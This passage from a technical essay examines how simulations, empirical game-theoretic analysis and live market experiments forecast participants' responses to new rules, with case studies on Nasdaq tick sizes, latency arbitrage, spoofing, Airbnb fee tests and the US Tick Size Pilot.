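A more serious limit is that the simulation may have been poorly suited to predicting how many market makers would quit. Outkin lists as one of the project's results that market makers were still profitable after the change, presumably in the simulation. Real market makers' revenue fell by almost three-quarters and nearly half of the firms stopped making markets, partly because of the crash and competition from electronic networks. The model replaced bankrupt strategies with new ones, which would tend to hide a decline in the number of dealers. A simulated market maker could learn to set better quotes, but the published descriptions mention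 no option to charge commissions or move into another business. Outkin later listed ways real participants can defeat a prediction, including leaving the market, setting up a rival venue and pressuring the regulator.

Few other modelers could repeat the exercise, because records that identify each dealer are rarely available outside an exchange. Outkin proposes using machine learning to combine many partly fitted models, and reports early success in reproducing prices from the London Stock Exchange. Reproducing those prices doesn't test whether the method can predict how a market responds to a new rule.

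Berkeley told Rothfeder that the model had "predictive power" and had shown him which issues he had to prepare for. The second claim is easier to accept, because an exchange that acted on the forecast would have known to watch for stepping ahead before it happened. But it would also have bought too much capacity for trading volume and worried unnecessarily about the accuracy of prices.

### A numerical forecast from KapSyn

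Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka, a team in Vienna, made a more precise forecast with a simulator called KapSyn. In *Tick size and spreads* (2004), they predicted that quoted spreads would fall by 7.91% on average, with results for individual shares and market conditions ranging from a rise of 2.82% to a fall of 15.51%. They wrote after Nasdaq had switched to decimal pricing but state that no results were yet available.

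Spreads actually fell far more. Nasdaq reported in June 2001 that they had dropped by more than half, and GAO, comparing spreads over several years, found a drop of 68%.

KapSyn's market makers narrowed their spreads when they attracted fewer orders than their rivals, and widened them when their profits fell behind. The team simulated four shares in rising, volatile and falling markets, with seven tick sizes from 50 cents down to one cent, and ran each combination 15 times. For each share and type of market, they then fitted a straight line,

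$$\text{spread} = d + k \times \text{tick},$$

where $d$ is the spread that would remain with an infinitely small tick and $k$ is how much the spread changes for each extra cent of tick. They read their forecast off this line.

Their simulations produced very different results at the two tick sizes. The table shows the results for each tick size, averaged over the three types of market. The right-hand column is calculated from the spreads that Loistl and colleagues report.

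| Share (starting price) | Change in spread, from the line | Change in spread, from the simulations at 1/16 and 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Palm ($7) | −4% | −54% |
| Cisco ($18) | −2% | +29% |
| Juniper ($44) | −10% | −91% |
| Genzyme ($96) | −15% | −92% |
| Average | −8% | −52% |

The problem is visible in the results for Genzyme, whose simulated spread stayed at 50 cents or more at every tick size down to a thirty-second of a dollar, then fell to about 6 cents at a sixty-fourth. A straight line through all seven points misses that sudden drop. Loistl and colleagues left it to future research to test whether a curve would fit better.

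They trusted the line because it had worked for the 1997 tick reduction. For shares above $10, it put the fall in spreads at 13.7% in a rising market, and two studies of real trading had found falls of 10.9% and 14.7%. But a straight line implies that each cent off the tick has the same effect. The tick shrank by 6.25 cents in 1997 and by 5.25 cents in 2001, so the line would predict a slightly smaller drop in spreads, in cents, for 2001 regardless of how traders responded to the new prices.

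The −52% average in the right-hand column is close to the real result, but probably by coincidence. It combines falls of over 90% with a rise for Cisco, one of the busiest shares on Nasdaq, whereas GAO found that spreads on the most actively traded Nasdaq shares fell by 79%.

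## Adding strategic choice with empirical game-theoretic analysis

The dealers in the Nasdaq and KapSyn models adjusted their quotes by rules the modellers had picked, and different rules could have produced different forecasts. Empirical game-theoretic analysis is another way to estimate $b(m')$, the behaviour under new rules. An analyst lists strategies that participants might use, runs a simulator to measure what each one earns against the others, and works out which ones participants would keep using if they knew those earnings. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to the early 2000s, when researchers at IBM used it to study pricing and bidding among up to twenty simulated agents.

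### From simulation runs to an equilibrium

A strategy here is a complete rule for acting, such as "offer 30% of what the item is worth to me". The analysis goes like this:

1. Choose a few strategies that participants could use.
2. Run the simulator many times on each combination of strategies and average what every participant earns.
3. Put the averages in a payoff table. The participants, their strategies and this table make up the empirical game.
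4. Solve the game for an equilibrium.
5. Search for a strategy outside the table that would earn more against that equilibrium.
6. If the search finds one, add it, simulate the new combinations and go back to step 4. Otherwise stop.

A participant's best response is the strategy that earns the most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone's strategy is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by switching alone. Equilibrium strategies may be mixed, which means that participants choose among several strategies with fixed probabilities. Regret measures how far a combination $\sigma$ is from equilibrium:

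$$\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \Big[\max_{s'} u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\Big]$$

Here $u_i(\sigma)$ is participant $i$'s average payoff, and $u_i(s', \sigma_{-i})$ is what $i$ would earn on average by switching to $s'$ while the others kept their strategies. Regret is the most that any participant could gain by switching alone, and it is zero in a Nash equilibrium.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of auctions. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of their winnings. They simulated each combination of strategies 10,000 times. In the only equilibrium where every bidder sticks to one strategy, all three offer 30% and earn 51.5 each. If one bidder alone switched to 50%, they would win more items but pay more for them, and earn only 44.2.

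### Two dealers after a cut in tick size

In an invented example, two dealers both quote a wide spread (strategy H). The exchange then cuts the tick size, so a dealer can quote a slightly narrower spread (U) or a much narrower one (V). The table shows what a dealer earns with each strategy, depending on the other dealer's strategy.

| | Rival plays H | Rival plays U | Rival plays V |
|---|---|---|---|
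| H | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| U | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| V | 9 | 7 | 3 |

A simulator whose dealers never change their quotes would forecast that each keeps earning 10. But either dealer could earn 12 by switching to U, so the regret of this combination is 2. If the analyst has considered only H and U, U is the better choice whatever the rival does (12 against 10, or 6 against 4). Both dealers end up playing U and earn 6 each, so the fixed-behaviour forecast is two-thirds too high.

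Now suppose the analyst discovers V, which earns 7 against U. The regret of both playing U rises from 0 to 1, so it is no longer an equilibrium. Both playing V isn't one either, because each would earn 3 and could get 5 by going back to U. If each dealer plays U with probability $p$ and V otherwise, neither can gain by changing the mix when the two strategies earn the same:

$$6p + 5(1-p) = 7p + 3(1-p), \quad \text{so } p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

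Each dealer then earns $5\tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 5.67. H would earn only 3.33 against this mix, so neither dealer goes back to it.

Adding V lowers the forecast of dealers' profits only slightly, from 6 to 5.67. It matters much more to an exchange forecasting spreads, because each dealer now quotes the much narrower spread a third of the time.

### Response oracles

In early studies, analysts wrote most strategies by hand. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, automate the search for strategies with deep reinforcement learning. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a good response to given opponents. In each round, the program solves the current empirical game and trains a neural network against opponents drawn from the solution. It then adds the network to the game as a new strategy and simulates it against the existing ones.

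If the dealers' game started with H alone, the program would first train against H and find U. It would then train against U and find V, and next train against a mix of two-thirds U and one-third V. If nothing earned more than 5.67 against that mix, the program would stop.

Adding a strategy can make the solution worse. Wellman and colleagues give a four-strategy game in which adding the strategies one at a time produces solutions with regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0, so stopping after three strategies gives a worse solution than stopping after one. Training only against the current equilibrium can also produce a network that exploits a few opponents and does badly against others. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed keeping every earlier strategy in the training mix with at least a small probability. Researchers still don't know which training mix works best for which kind of game.

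Training a network can take millions of simulated games, which rules out slow simulators such as a society of language-model agents. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training with a language model that writes each new strategy as a program. The prompt gives the model the rules, the commands its program may use, and either the current opponents' code or a summary of their behavior. The program plays against those opponents, and the model can use the score to revise it. An earlier method, LLM-PSRO (2025), had a language model write several programs and kept the best one, but the model did not use the scores to revise them.

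The Google DeepMind team tested the method on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 rounds. Random play can't lose on average, but a good player also exploits patterns in an opponent's moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote strategies over 20 iterations of the procedure, and the researchers then played the resulting mix against 43 programs from past competitions. The table gives net points per match.

| | Average gain | Loss to the toughest opponent |
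|---|---|---|
| Language model, revising one program at a time | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model, evolving many programs at once | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |

The language model did far better than the PSRO baseline. But contextual regret minimisation, a learning method that uses no language model, beat both versions on both measures. Its figures come from an earlier study. The competitions took place around 2000 and their winners are well known, so Gemini may have learned winning ideas from its training data. It might find fewer good strategies for a market rule that nobody has written about.

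The main attraction for a builder is that people can read the strategies. A strategy that makes large profits in a simulated market may exploit a real loophole in a rule or just a bug in the simulator, and it is easier to tell which if the strategy is a commented program rather than a neural network. Hennes and colleagues tested only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They expect the method to work in other games, but markets and social platforms have many participants, and some outcomes there benefit everyone.

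### How payoff errors affect the solution

Because simulations involve chance, the payoffs in the table are only estimates. Suppose each estimate $\hat u$ is within $e$ of $u$, the average that the simulator would give after infinitely many runs. If $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, then for any alternative strategy $s'$,

$$u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) \le \hat u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) + e \le \hat u_i(\sigma) + e \le u_i(\sigma) + 2e.$$

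The first and last steps follow from the error limit, and the middle one holds because no player can gain by switching in the estimated game. So no player can gain more than $2e$ by switching in the simulated game, which makes $\sigma$ a $2e$-equilibrium of that game. The proof also works for mixed strategies, because an average of payoffs that are each off by at most $e$ is also off by at most $e$.

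The dealers' game shows that the limit can't be tighter. With $e = 0.5$, the analyst could estimate a payoff of 6.5 both for U against U, where the true payoff is 6, and for V against U, where it is 7. Both dealers playing U would then look like an equilibrium, although either could gain 1, or $2e$, by switching to V.

A standard inequality gives the number of runs that guarantees a given $e$. If payoffs in single runs span a range of $c$ and the table has $k$ of them, then

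$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2k/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

runs per combination keep every estimate within $e$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If a dealer's earnings in one run can be anywhere from 0 to 20, keeping all nine payoffs within 0.5 with 95% probability takes about 4,700 runs for each of the six combinations.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) also prove in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that, with high probability, every equilibrium of the simulated game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one. An analyst who keeps all the approximate equilibria is therefore unlikely to miss a true one. On synthetic games, their algorithms were accurate more often than the theory predicts.

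These guarantees tend to be conservative. Wellman and colleagues ran a small auction game 20 times for each combination of strategies. Even a sharper formula than the one above, which accounts for how much payoffs vary between runs, guaranteed only that the estimates were within about 5.6 of the true values. The true regret of their solution was 0.01, which they could check because the game was simple enough to solve exactly. For games that can't be solved exactly, an analyst can repeatedly resample the recorded runs, rebuild the table each time, and see how much the regret varies. In the auction game, this method put regret below 0.72 with 95% confidence.

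But low regret doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Suppose U earned 10.1 against H instead of 12. If both dealers played H, neither could gain more than 0.1 by switching, and an error of 0.05 in two payoffs could make this pair of strategies look like an equilibrium. The analyst would forecast profits of 10, while the game's only equilibrium without V still pays 6.

### Too many combinations

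If each of $n$ participants can use any of $k$ strategies, there are $k^n$ combinations. When all participants are alike, it matters only how many of them use each strategy, so the number falls to

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}.$$

A game with three bidders and three strategies then has 10 combinations to simulate instead of 27. But a game with 28 traders and 11 strategies, the size of one of the market studies below, still has about 473 million, and each has to be simulated thousands of times.

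Simulating a smaller market would take less computation but could give the wrong answer. In the auction described above, Wellman and colleagues also tried five bidders. If all five offer 30%, each earns 37.6, but a bidder who switches alone to 50% earns 39.2. With three bidders, the same switch lowered earnings, so someone using the three-bidder simulation would wrongly predict that five bidders would all stay at 30%.

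Player reduction avoids this problem by simulating the full population in far fewer combinations of strategies. To reduce 28 traders to four players, the analyst assigns a strategy to one trader, splits the other 27 into three groups of nine, and assigns one strategy to each group. This method is called deviation-preserving reduction because it measures what one trader gains by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. In an older version, each of the four players controlled seven traders, so seven would switch at once and could move the price in a way that one trader would not. With 11 strategies, deviation-preserving reduction requires simulating the full market in at most 3,146 combinations.

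The reduction relies on payoffs changing smoothly as more traders adopt a strategy. The analyst simulates what a strategy earns when 0, 9, 18 or 27 others use it, but not 4. If undercutting is profitable only while fewer than nine others do it, the analyst will miss where it stops being profitable. Wellman and colleagues warn that the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. However, they cite a study of markets with up to 216 traders in which the error was small compared with the models' ordinary variation.

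Analysts can also skip most combinations. To check whether all traders using the same one of 11 strategies is an equilibrium, they need to simulate only that combination and the ten in which one trader switches. They can also stop sampling a combination once it is clearly not an equilibrium, or adjust the results for chance. In a supply-chain game where each run took seven hours of computing, one team adjusted earnings for the strength of customer demand, which cut the computing needed by up to half. A 2025 method by Shao and colleagues statistically predicts missing payoffs and is deliberately biased towards equilibria that the existing runs support well.

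### Latency arbitrage

When a share trades on two exchanges and news of prices takes time to travel between them, the exchanges' quotes can cross. A buyer on one exchange might bid 100.04 while a seller on the other, who hasn't seen the bid, offers at 100.01. In latency arbitrage, a faster trader buys at 100.01, sells at 100.04 and keeps the 0.03 that the buyer and seller would otherwise have shared.

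Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman first simulated latency arbitrage in 2013. Their ordinary traders each acted once, using the same fixed strategy of random bidding, and they ran each version of the market 200 times. They concluded that it lowers surplus (the total gains from trade) and has mixed effects on liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price).

Wah and Wellman (2016), in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, let traders act repeatedly and choose how much profit to demand on each order. They solved for equilibrium in each version of the market, with three sets of conditions and 50,000 runs per experiment. Latency arbitrage again lowered surplus, and this time also harmed liquidity. Because they changed both the market and the traders, we can't tell how much of the new result came from strategic choice. They also found that an exchange could eliminate this arbitrage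 by collecting orders for a short period and matching them all at once, which raised surplus further.

The conclusion depends heavily on how the traders behave. *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets* (Duffin and Cartlidge, 2018) replaced the random traders in the 2013 model with Zero Intelligence Plus traders, which adjust their profit margins. It reached the opposite conclusion, that latency arbitrage benefits markets split between exchanges. Unlike the 2016 traders, these traders adapted by a fixed rule and did not choose among strategies.

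Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026), in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, tried to rebuild the 2016 version and found that the published description left out necessary details. Using code that the original researchers had released for a later study, they reproduced the direction of most results. They could not match the numbers in markets where price news arrived with a delay, which is the condition that makes latency arbitrage possible.

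Many of the main findings depended on a "greedy" rule for when a trader accepts an available price instead of posting an order and waiting for a better one. Under a different interpretation of this rule, splitting trade between two exchanges shortened waiting times in every experiment and raised traders' gains in most. Solving for equilibrium let the traders choose settings within a family of strategies, but it could not correct a doubtful choice in how the researchers programmed the whole family. The payoffs also depend on that choice, so an analyst who changes it should solve the game again.

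Ratliff-Crain and colleagues also report that the SEC does not consider existing market simulations mature enough to guide its policies.

### Spoofing

Spoofing, which is illegal in the United States, is placing large orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misread demand. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studied it in simulated markets of 28 or 65 traders. Each trader could use any of 11 strategies. Seven ignored the order book, and the other four were learning strategies that used recent orders to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted. The researchers varied how much the share's value moved and how accurately traders could observe it, creating nine environments for each market size.

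They first solved the games without a spoofer. In most environments, at least some traders used the learning strategies, which usually raised surplus and brought prices closer to the share's value. In two environments with 28 traders, no trader learned from the order book, because the share's value changed too quickly for past orders to predict it well and traders had fairly good information of their own.

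Wang and colleagues then added a spoofer and held everyone else's strategy fixed. The spoofer kept an order to buy 200 shares just below the best bid, while each side of the book held an average of about 12 or 30 shares, depending on the market. Prices rose because the learning traders mistook the order for real demand. The table shows the average change in each group's total gains over 20,000 pairs of runs for each setting. Both runs in a pair had the same random events.

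| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who learn from the book | −184 | −238 |
| Traders who ignore it | +19 | +40 |
| Largest possible gains from trade | 18,389 | 43,526 |

Together, the traders lost about 0.9% of the possible gains in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one. The manipulator also gained little from spoofing. In the smaller market, buying one share cheaply and selling it later earned 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it.

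When the researchers solved the games again with the spoofer present, traders used the learning strategies less, but in most environments some still did. Reading the order book remained worthwhile in this model despite the false orders, so traders did not drive out spoofers by ignoring it. Spoofing lowered the traders' combined gains when their strategies were fixed. It generally still did after they adjusted, but its effect was unclear in two of the environments with 65 traders and very poor information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the noise and the false orders together pushed traders towards other strategies that earned more.

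The team also tested a new rule, under which the exchange hides the best few prices on each side of the order book. This makes it harder for a spoofer to place a convincing order, but also gives honest traders less to learn from. Hiding prices greatly reduced both the distortion and the profit from spoofing. Learning from the book generally remained competitive with one or two price levels hidden, but with four hidden, its use could drop sharply, and traders' gains fell. An exchange that assumed traders would keep their old strategies would see the benefits but underestimate the harm of hiding too many levels.

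Solving a separate game for each candidate rule is called empirical mechanism design. The first study under that name, in 2006, examined a trading competition in which programs had bought far too many supplies. Wellman and colleagues report that higher storage charges reduced the purchases, but that no charge the analysts considered reasonable solved the problem. Someone planning to fix the competition by raising storage charges would therefore have known, before changing the rules, that this would not be enough.

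### Missing strategies and several equilibria

An equilibrium can be misleading if the analysis leaves out an important strategy. In the main part of the 2021 study, the spoofer followed one fixed strategy and could cancel its orders instantly, so none of them traded by accident. The team also tested spoofers that probe for the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk outweighed the gains. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tested two new spoofing strategies and found that spoofers make money in very different ways depending on how liquid the market is. Spoofing was also much less profitable and less harmful in liquid markets. A program that searches for strategies reduces the risk of missing one but, like Facebook's learning bots, it can use only the actions that the simulator allows.

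A game can also have several equilibria. Besides the mixed equilibrium, the dealers' game has two in which one dealer plays U and earns 5 while the other plays V and earns 7. Neither can gain by switching, and the average profit is 6, compared with 5.67 in the mixed equilibrium. The analysis doesn't show which equilibrium two real dealers would reach, or which of them would earn 7. If every equilibrium favours the same rule, a builder can still choose between rules with some confidence. But Wang and colleagues searched only part of the possible combinations and say that their markets may have more equilibria.

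### People out of equilibrium

Real participants may take a long time to reach an equilibrium, as the advertising bidders did, or may hardly respond, like many of the YouTubers. An analyst can allow for this by assuming that people choose better strategies more often but not always. In one common version, known as logit quantal response, a dealer choosing between H and U picks U with probability

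$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda g}},$$

where $g$ is the gain from U over H and $\lambda$ is how strongly people respond to gains. (The $e$ here is the mathematical constant, not the payoff error.) U always earns 2 more than H, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ each dealer plays U 73% of the time and earns about 7.1 on average. This forecast lies between the 10 of fixed behaviour and the 6 of equilibrium. The analyst has to estimate $\lambda$ from past behaviour, which brings back the problem of whether people will respond to the new rule as they did to old ones.

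Analysts can also model the path towards equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, a rule borrowed from biology, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Suppose many dealers meet in pairs, and nearly all play H at first. V then earns about 9 while the average is about 10, so its share shrinks. It starts to spread only after more than half the dealers have switched to U. Someone who watched only the early stage would wrongly conclude that V was dying out. The equations give the order of events, but predicting when they happen also requires data on how fast dealers switch.

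### Errors in the simulator

Even a perfect solution applies only to the simulated game. If the simulator's payoffs can differ from real ones by up to $d$, the limit on what someone could gain by switching strategies rises from $2e$ to $2(e+d)$. More runs reduce $e$ but not $d$, and calculating $d$ requires evidence from real participants. The doubtful greedy rule in the latency-arbitrage model contributes to $d$, so 50,000 runs per experiment could not have revealed the problem.

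Payoffs are easier to specify for traders, who mostly want money, than for people on a social platform. An analyst modeling the creators on the invented video platform would need to know how many extra clicks make up for lost trust. A political party values reach mainly because it may bring votes and donations, which the platform can't observe. The analyst would have to guess what reach is worth to the party before working out whether the party would switch to attacks.

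## Simulation compared with staged release and market-wide trials

A live trial needs no assumption about how much a political party values reach, because the real party decides how to respond. But an ordinary A/B test can still mislead when participants compete. Suppose a rental site raises its fee on half its listings, and each half would otherwise get 100 bookings. Ten guests turn away from the more expensive half. Six of them book in the other half and four give up. The test records 90 bookings against 106, so the higher fee appears to lose 16 bookings. If the site raised the fee on every listing, those six guests would find nothing cheaper there. If they booked anyway, the loss would be only 4 bookings per hundred.

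### Cluster-randomised experiments

A cluster-randomised experiment gives one version to a whole group of participants who compete or interact, so that most of the interference stays inside the group. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much this changes the estimated effect of a fee change on Airbnb. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search session into clusters of up to 1,000. For six days in March 2019, they changed the guest fee on 2.6 million listings, raising it on some and lowering it on others. They assigned the fee listing by listing in a quarter of the clusters and cluster by cluster in the rest.

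The estimated loss was 0.345 bookings per listing with randomisation by listing and 0.277 with randomisation by cluster. About 20% of the listing-randomised estimate was therefore bias, give or take 9 percentage points. The true share is probably higher, because guests can also compare listings in different clusters. The estimated bias was 29% in places with few searches per available night and 12% in places with many, but that difference could be due to chance.

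Clustering also reduces precision. The clustered part of the trial had three times as many listings as the other part, but it randomised only 5,960 clusters, and its estimate was barely more precise.

Hosts had little time in six days to change their prices in response, so the trial mostly measured how guests reacted. Dividing the market into clusters also can't separate things that the whole platform shares. If two versions of a recommender train on the same log, each learns from what the other tried. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyses this form of interference.

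### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment alternates the whole market between rules over time. Everyone has the same rule at any moment, so there is no untreated half for customers to move to. According to *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), DoorDash and Lyft are among the companies that use this design.

Its main weakness is carryover, the effect of one period's rule on the next period's outcome. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out the best times to switch for a given length of carryover. In ride-hailing, for example, drivers whom the old rule sent across town are still there when the new rule starts. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes that the influence of the past fades as

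$$e^{-t/t_{\text{mix}}},$$

where $t$ is the time since the switch and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is how slowly the market adjusts. Suppose $t_{\text{mix}}$ is 20 minutes and the outcome moves towards its new level at this rate. An experiment that alternates every hour would then measure only 40% of the full effect, because each period begins near the other rule's outcome. Discarding the first half of every hour, known as a burn-in, raises this to 78%. Alternating every four hours without a burn-in gives 83%, but leaves only six periods a day to compare.

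Some markets adjust too slowly for any practical switchback interval. Holtz and colleagues point out that Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book. Switchbacks also miss any response that requires a commitment, since a driver, for example, won't buy a larger car for a rule that applies every other hour.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, and checks for problems before each step. This limits the damage from bugs and bad immediate effects. Releasing region by region also leaves a comparison group, as the publishers that hadn't yet changed their auctions were for those that had. This design accounts for interference within a region but not between regions.

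In a staged release, participants' incentive to change their behavior grows with the share of users included, so they may not respond until late. On the invented video platform, exaggerating a title gained a creator 50 clicks under the old ranking and 119 under the new one, when few others exaggerated. If the new ranking reaches 10% of viewers, the gain is about 57 clicks, and at 50% it is about 85. A creator who needs 100 extra clicks to make up for lost trust would start exaggerating only once the release passed about 72%, so the company could complete both earlier stages successfully and learn little about how this creator would respond to a full release.

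Some companies keep a small group of users on the old version after launch, but this can also hide the response. Once 80% of titles are exaggerated, viewers on the old ranking see them too. Their satisfaction per 1,000 showings would be 64, compared with 63 for viewers on the new ranking. A comparison of the two groups would show a loss of about 1, although satisfaction on the new ranking had fallen by 15 from the original 78. To measure the full loss, the company would need to compare satisfaction with its level before launch and rule out other causes of the change.

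### The Tick Size Pilot

The US Tick Size Pilot was a much larger trial, and it lasted two years. In 2012 Congress worried that the one-cent tick, which had reached Nasdaq in 2001, gave dealers too little reason to trade small companies' shares. From October 2016 the SEC's trial raised the tick to five cents for about 1,200 small companies and left a similar number at one cent. Rindi and Werner (2019), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, describe its three test groups of about 400 shares:

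- In the first, traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between.
- In the second, most trades also had to take place in five-cent steps.
- In the third, traders also had to give priority to orders displayed publicly, unless they could offer a meaningfully better price elsewhere.

Almost all of the change in spreads and depth (the number of shares available at the best prices) came from the quoting rule. The table shows the rule's estimated effects relative to the control shares.

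| Spread before the pilot | Change in quoted spread | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| All test shares | +1.45 cents (+17%) | +2,176 (+275%) |
| 5 cents or less | +3.19 cents (+112%) | +3,450 (+326%) |
| 10 cents or more | −2.60 cents (−12%) | +456 (+82%) |

For shares with narrow spreads, the effect was largely mechanical, because a two-cent spread is impossible with a five-cent tick. Traders' behaviour mattered more for shares with wide spreads. Stepping ahead of someone's order now cost five cents a share instead of one, so traders were more willing to post orders, and spreads narrowed. Werner, Rindi and two colleagues published a theoretical model of an order book with strategic traders that implies this pattern, but only after the pilot.

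*Tick Sizes and Market Quality* (Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues, 2022), a study by economists at the SEC, tested whether the effects reversed when the pilot ended. They generally did for shares with very narrow or very wide spreads, but the evidence was inconclusive for spreads between about 8 and 15 cents. Small trades in narrow-spread shares became more expensive, while trades of 10,000 shares became cheaper in every group. A forecast of the average spread would therefore have predicted poorly which traders would gain.

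The pilot had interference even with 1,200 control shares. Rindi and Werner found that quoted spreads on the control shares rose by 1.77 cents, although their tick hadn't changed. Spreads on similar shares outside the pilot hardly moved. Market makers may have shifted their attention to the test shares, where they could now earn more. If so, the test shares' spreads rose by about 3.2 cents in total, over twice the usual estimate. Neither figure estimates the effect of a five-cent tick on every share, because market makers would then have no reason to leave one group for the other.

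### Why participants may not adapt to a trial

Firms have less reason to invest in responding to a rule they expect to end. Suppose a new trading strategy costs $3 million to build and would earn $100,000 a month on the test shares in a two-year pilot. It would earn only $2.4 million during the pilot, so no firm would build it just for that. Under a permanent rule, it would pay for itself in 30 months, or in 15 if the rule covered twice as much trading. The strategy might therefore become common after a full launch even though no firm used it in the pilot.

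The pilot couldn't measure some responses. Congress was also concerned that few companies were going public, but the pilot covered only companies that already had. An owner deciding whether to list a company would care about trading conditions for many years, and the trial lasted only two years.

Participants in a trial may also know that regulators are watching. A firm that profits from the trial rule has a reason to behave well until the rule becomes permanent. A simulation can avoid this problem by having firms treat the rule as permanent from the start, but its builder still has to know which strategies such firms would find.

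### When a live trial does harm or cannot run

Rindi and Werner estimate that the Tick Size Pilot raised trading costs for small orders by almost half, and more than doubled them for shares with narrow spreads. In Airbnb's trial, hosts who hadn't chosen a higher fee lost bookings. Running a simulation harms nobody, which is a strong reason to use one to discard bad options before a live trial. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) makes this case for social platforms, where ethical and legal concerns limit live experiments, and argues that experiments on people should then test what the simulation suggests.

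Sometimes a partial release is impossible. An exchange can't rank the same orders by two priority rules at once. A rule that halts all trading in a crash can't apply to half the market, and a trial in calm months wouldn't test it. Builders then have to rely on simulations, laboratory experiments and evidence from other markets that have already made the change. Simulation is most useful in these cases, where its forecasts are also hardest to check.

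### Using simulation to plan and interpret a trial

Even when a live trial is possible, simulation can help design it. *Balancing Interference and Correlation in Spatial Experimental Designs* (2025) uses a ride-sharing simulator to choose how to divide a city into areas for an experiment. The simulator generates orders from historical data, and a pretrained model predicts whether each driver accepts. The researchers first simulate many days with each dispatch rule applied across the whole city to find the effect of a full launch, then check which division of the city recovers that effect most accurately. In *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), Sergei Pankratev of DoorDash uses simulations to check how often different analyses of a switchback experiment would produce false positives. The simulated drivers in the ride-sharing study follow patterns from past data,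 so a design that does well in the simulator may still miss new strategies that real drivers adopt.

A simpler model can show that a planned experiment is too small. Engineers at Snap ran experiments in which both sides had identical rules, so that any difference came from the design itself. *The Price of Isolation* reports that cutting the creators available to an isolated group from 70% to 10% lowered viewing time for newly surfaced content by 12.3%. In the paper's model, if outstanding matches between viewers and videos are common enough, a group that keeps a fraction $p$ of all creators loses a share

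$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

of match quality, where a higher $\alpha$ means that outstanding matches are rarer. By this formula, the 12.3% drop implies an $\alpha$ of about 15. To keep the loss below 5%, each side of an experiment would then need nearly half of all creators. Snap's engineers propose making this kind of calculation before launch and switching to another design if the loss is too large.

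Simulation can also help explain a result. Holtz and colleagues built a simple simulation of a rental market in which sellers never react to each other, and interference still appeared. They also found that only 13% of Airbnb hosts searched for specific dates in their own area over a month. Both findings suggest that the bias came mainly from guests choosing between listings, the kind of interference their clusters reduce.

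The closest example to a joint forecast is *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses simulated customers in place of part of a live trial. The trial added new features to an online shop's fast-delivery options in some American regions. The team created more than 17,000 personas and had a language model choose a delivery option for each, using real past orders. The model often got the direction of the effect right but its size wrong. The team corrected this by giving some simulated choices more weight until the totals matched the real results in 10% of the regions.

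In the remaining regions, the corrected simulation estimated that same-day delivery's share of orders fell by 0.65 percentage points, plus or minus 0.10. The full trial had found a fall of 0.60, plus or minus 0.08. A trial in a tenth of the regions would normally have a margin of error about three times as wide as the full trial's, roughly 0.25, so the method could make trials much smaller. However, the simulation was run after the real trial had finished, and each simulated customer chose independently. The result supports using simulation to extend a measured customer response to similar regions, but it doesn't show how rival shops would respond.

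### Recording a forecast and planning a reversal

A company can combine the methods by deciding in advance what would prove its simulation wrong. It first uses the simulation to find the most serious risks and the measures that would reveal them earliest. On the invented video platform, a simulator with fixed creators and one with strategic creators both predict 2% more clicks on the first day, so early click data can't distinguish them. They differ in how many titles they predict creators will exaggerate.

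| Share of titles exaggerated under the new ranking | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Satisfaction per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 107 | 77 |
| 20% | 114 | 75 |
| 80% | 143 | 63 |

When the share of exaggerated titles has doubled to 20%, satisfaction has fallen by only 2 units and clicks are at their highest level so far. Measuring that share therefore gives an earlier warning than measuring satisfaction or clicks.

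The company then records its forecast before launch, with a range and a date. It might predict that 10% to 15% of new titles will be exaggerated eight weeks after full release, and commit to restoring the old ranking if the share stays above 20% for two weeks. Someone outside the product team should keep the record, because a team that has just launched a feature has a reason to move the threshold. BiosGroup's forecasts for Nasdaq mostly lacked ranges and dates.

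Early live data can show that the forecast is wrong but can't fully confirm it. If the share is still 10% after a week, creators may not have noticed the change yet. The company needs to keep measuring the share until well after it expects them to have responded, and it can use the simulation to estimate how often normal variation would cause a false alarm.

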